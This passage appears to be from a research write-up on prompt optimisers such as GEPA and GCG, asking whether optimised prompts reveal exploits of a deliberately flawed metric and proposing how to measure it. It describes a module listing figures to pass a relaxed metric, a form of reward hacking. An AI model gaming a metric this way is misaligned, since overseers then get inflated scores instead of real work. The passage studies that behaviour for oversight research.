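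A prompt stored as text is not necessarily readable. GCG, which Biddulph and Carroll mention as an exception, can produce strings of tokens that look random but still control a model's behaviour. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that such prompts rely on rare tokens. GEPA's prompts are readable mainly because a language model wrote them in ordinary language. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless someone trains the optimiser model to write that way.

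Written feedback could still affect how well a readable prompt explains an exploit. An optimiser that receives only prompts and scores may find wording that works without any information about why it works. For example, it might find that "Give a thorough answer with all relevant figures" scores well under the relaxed metric. A person reading that instruction wouldn't learn from it that the module is listing figures to get past the metric. An optimiser that also receives the outputs, or an explanation of each score, is more likely to connect the listed figures to the higher score and describe that connection in the prompt. In this experiment, GEPA received the examples and responses as well as the rewards, which may be why its prompts described the exploits so fully.

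An experimenter who planted a flaw in a metric and varied the feedback could also measure this effect by checking which optimised prompts describe the exploit. The comparison should use prompts that lead to similar rates of exploitation, as Biddulph and Carroll's did. Otherwise, one kind of feedback could seem more revealing just because it produced more exploits to describe.
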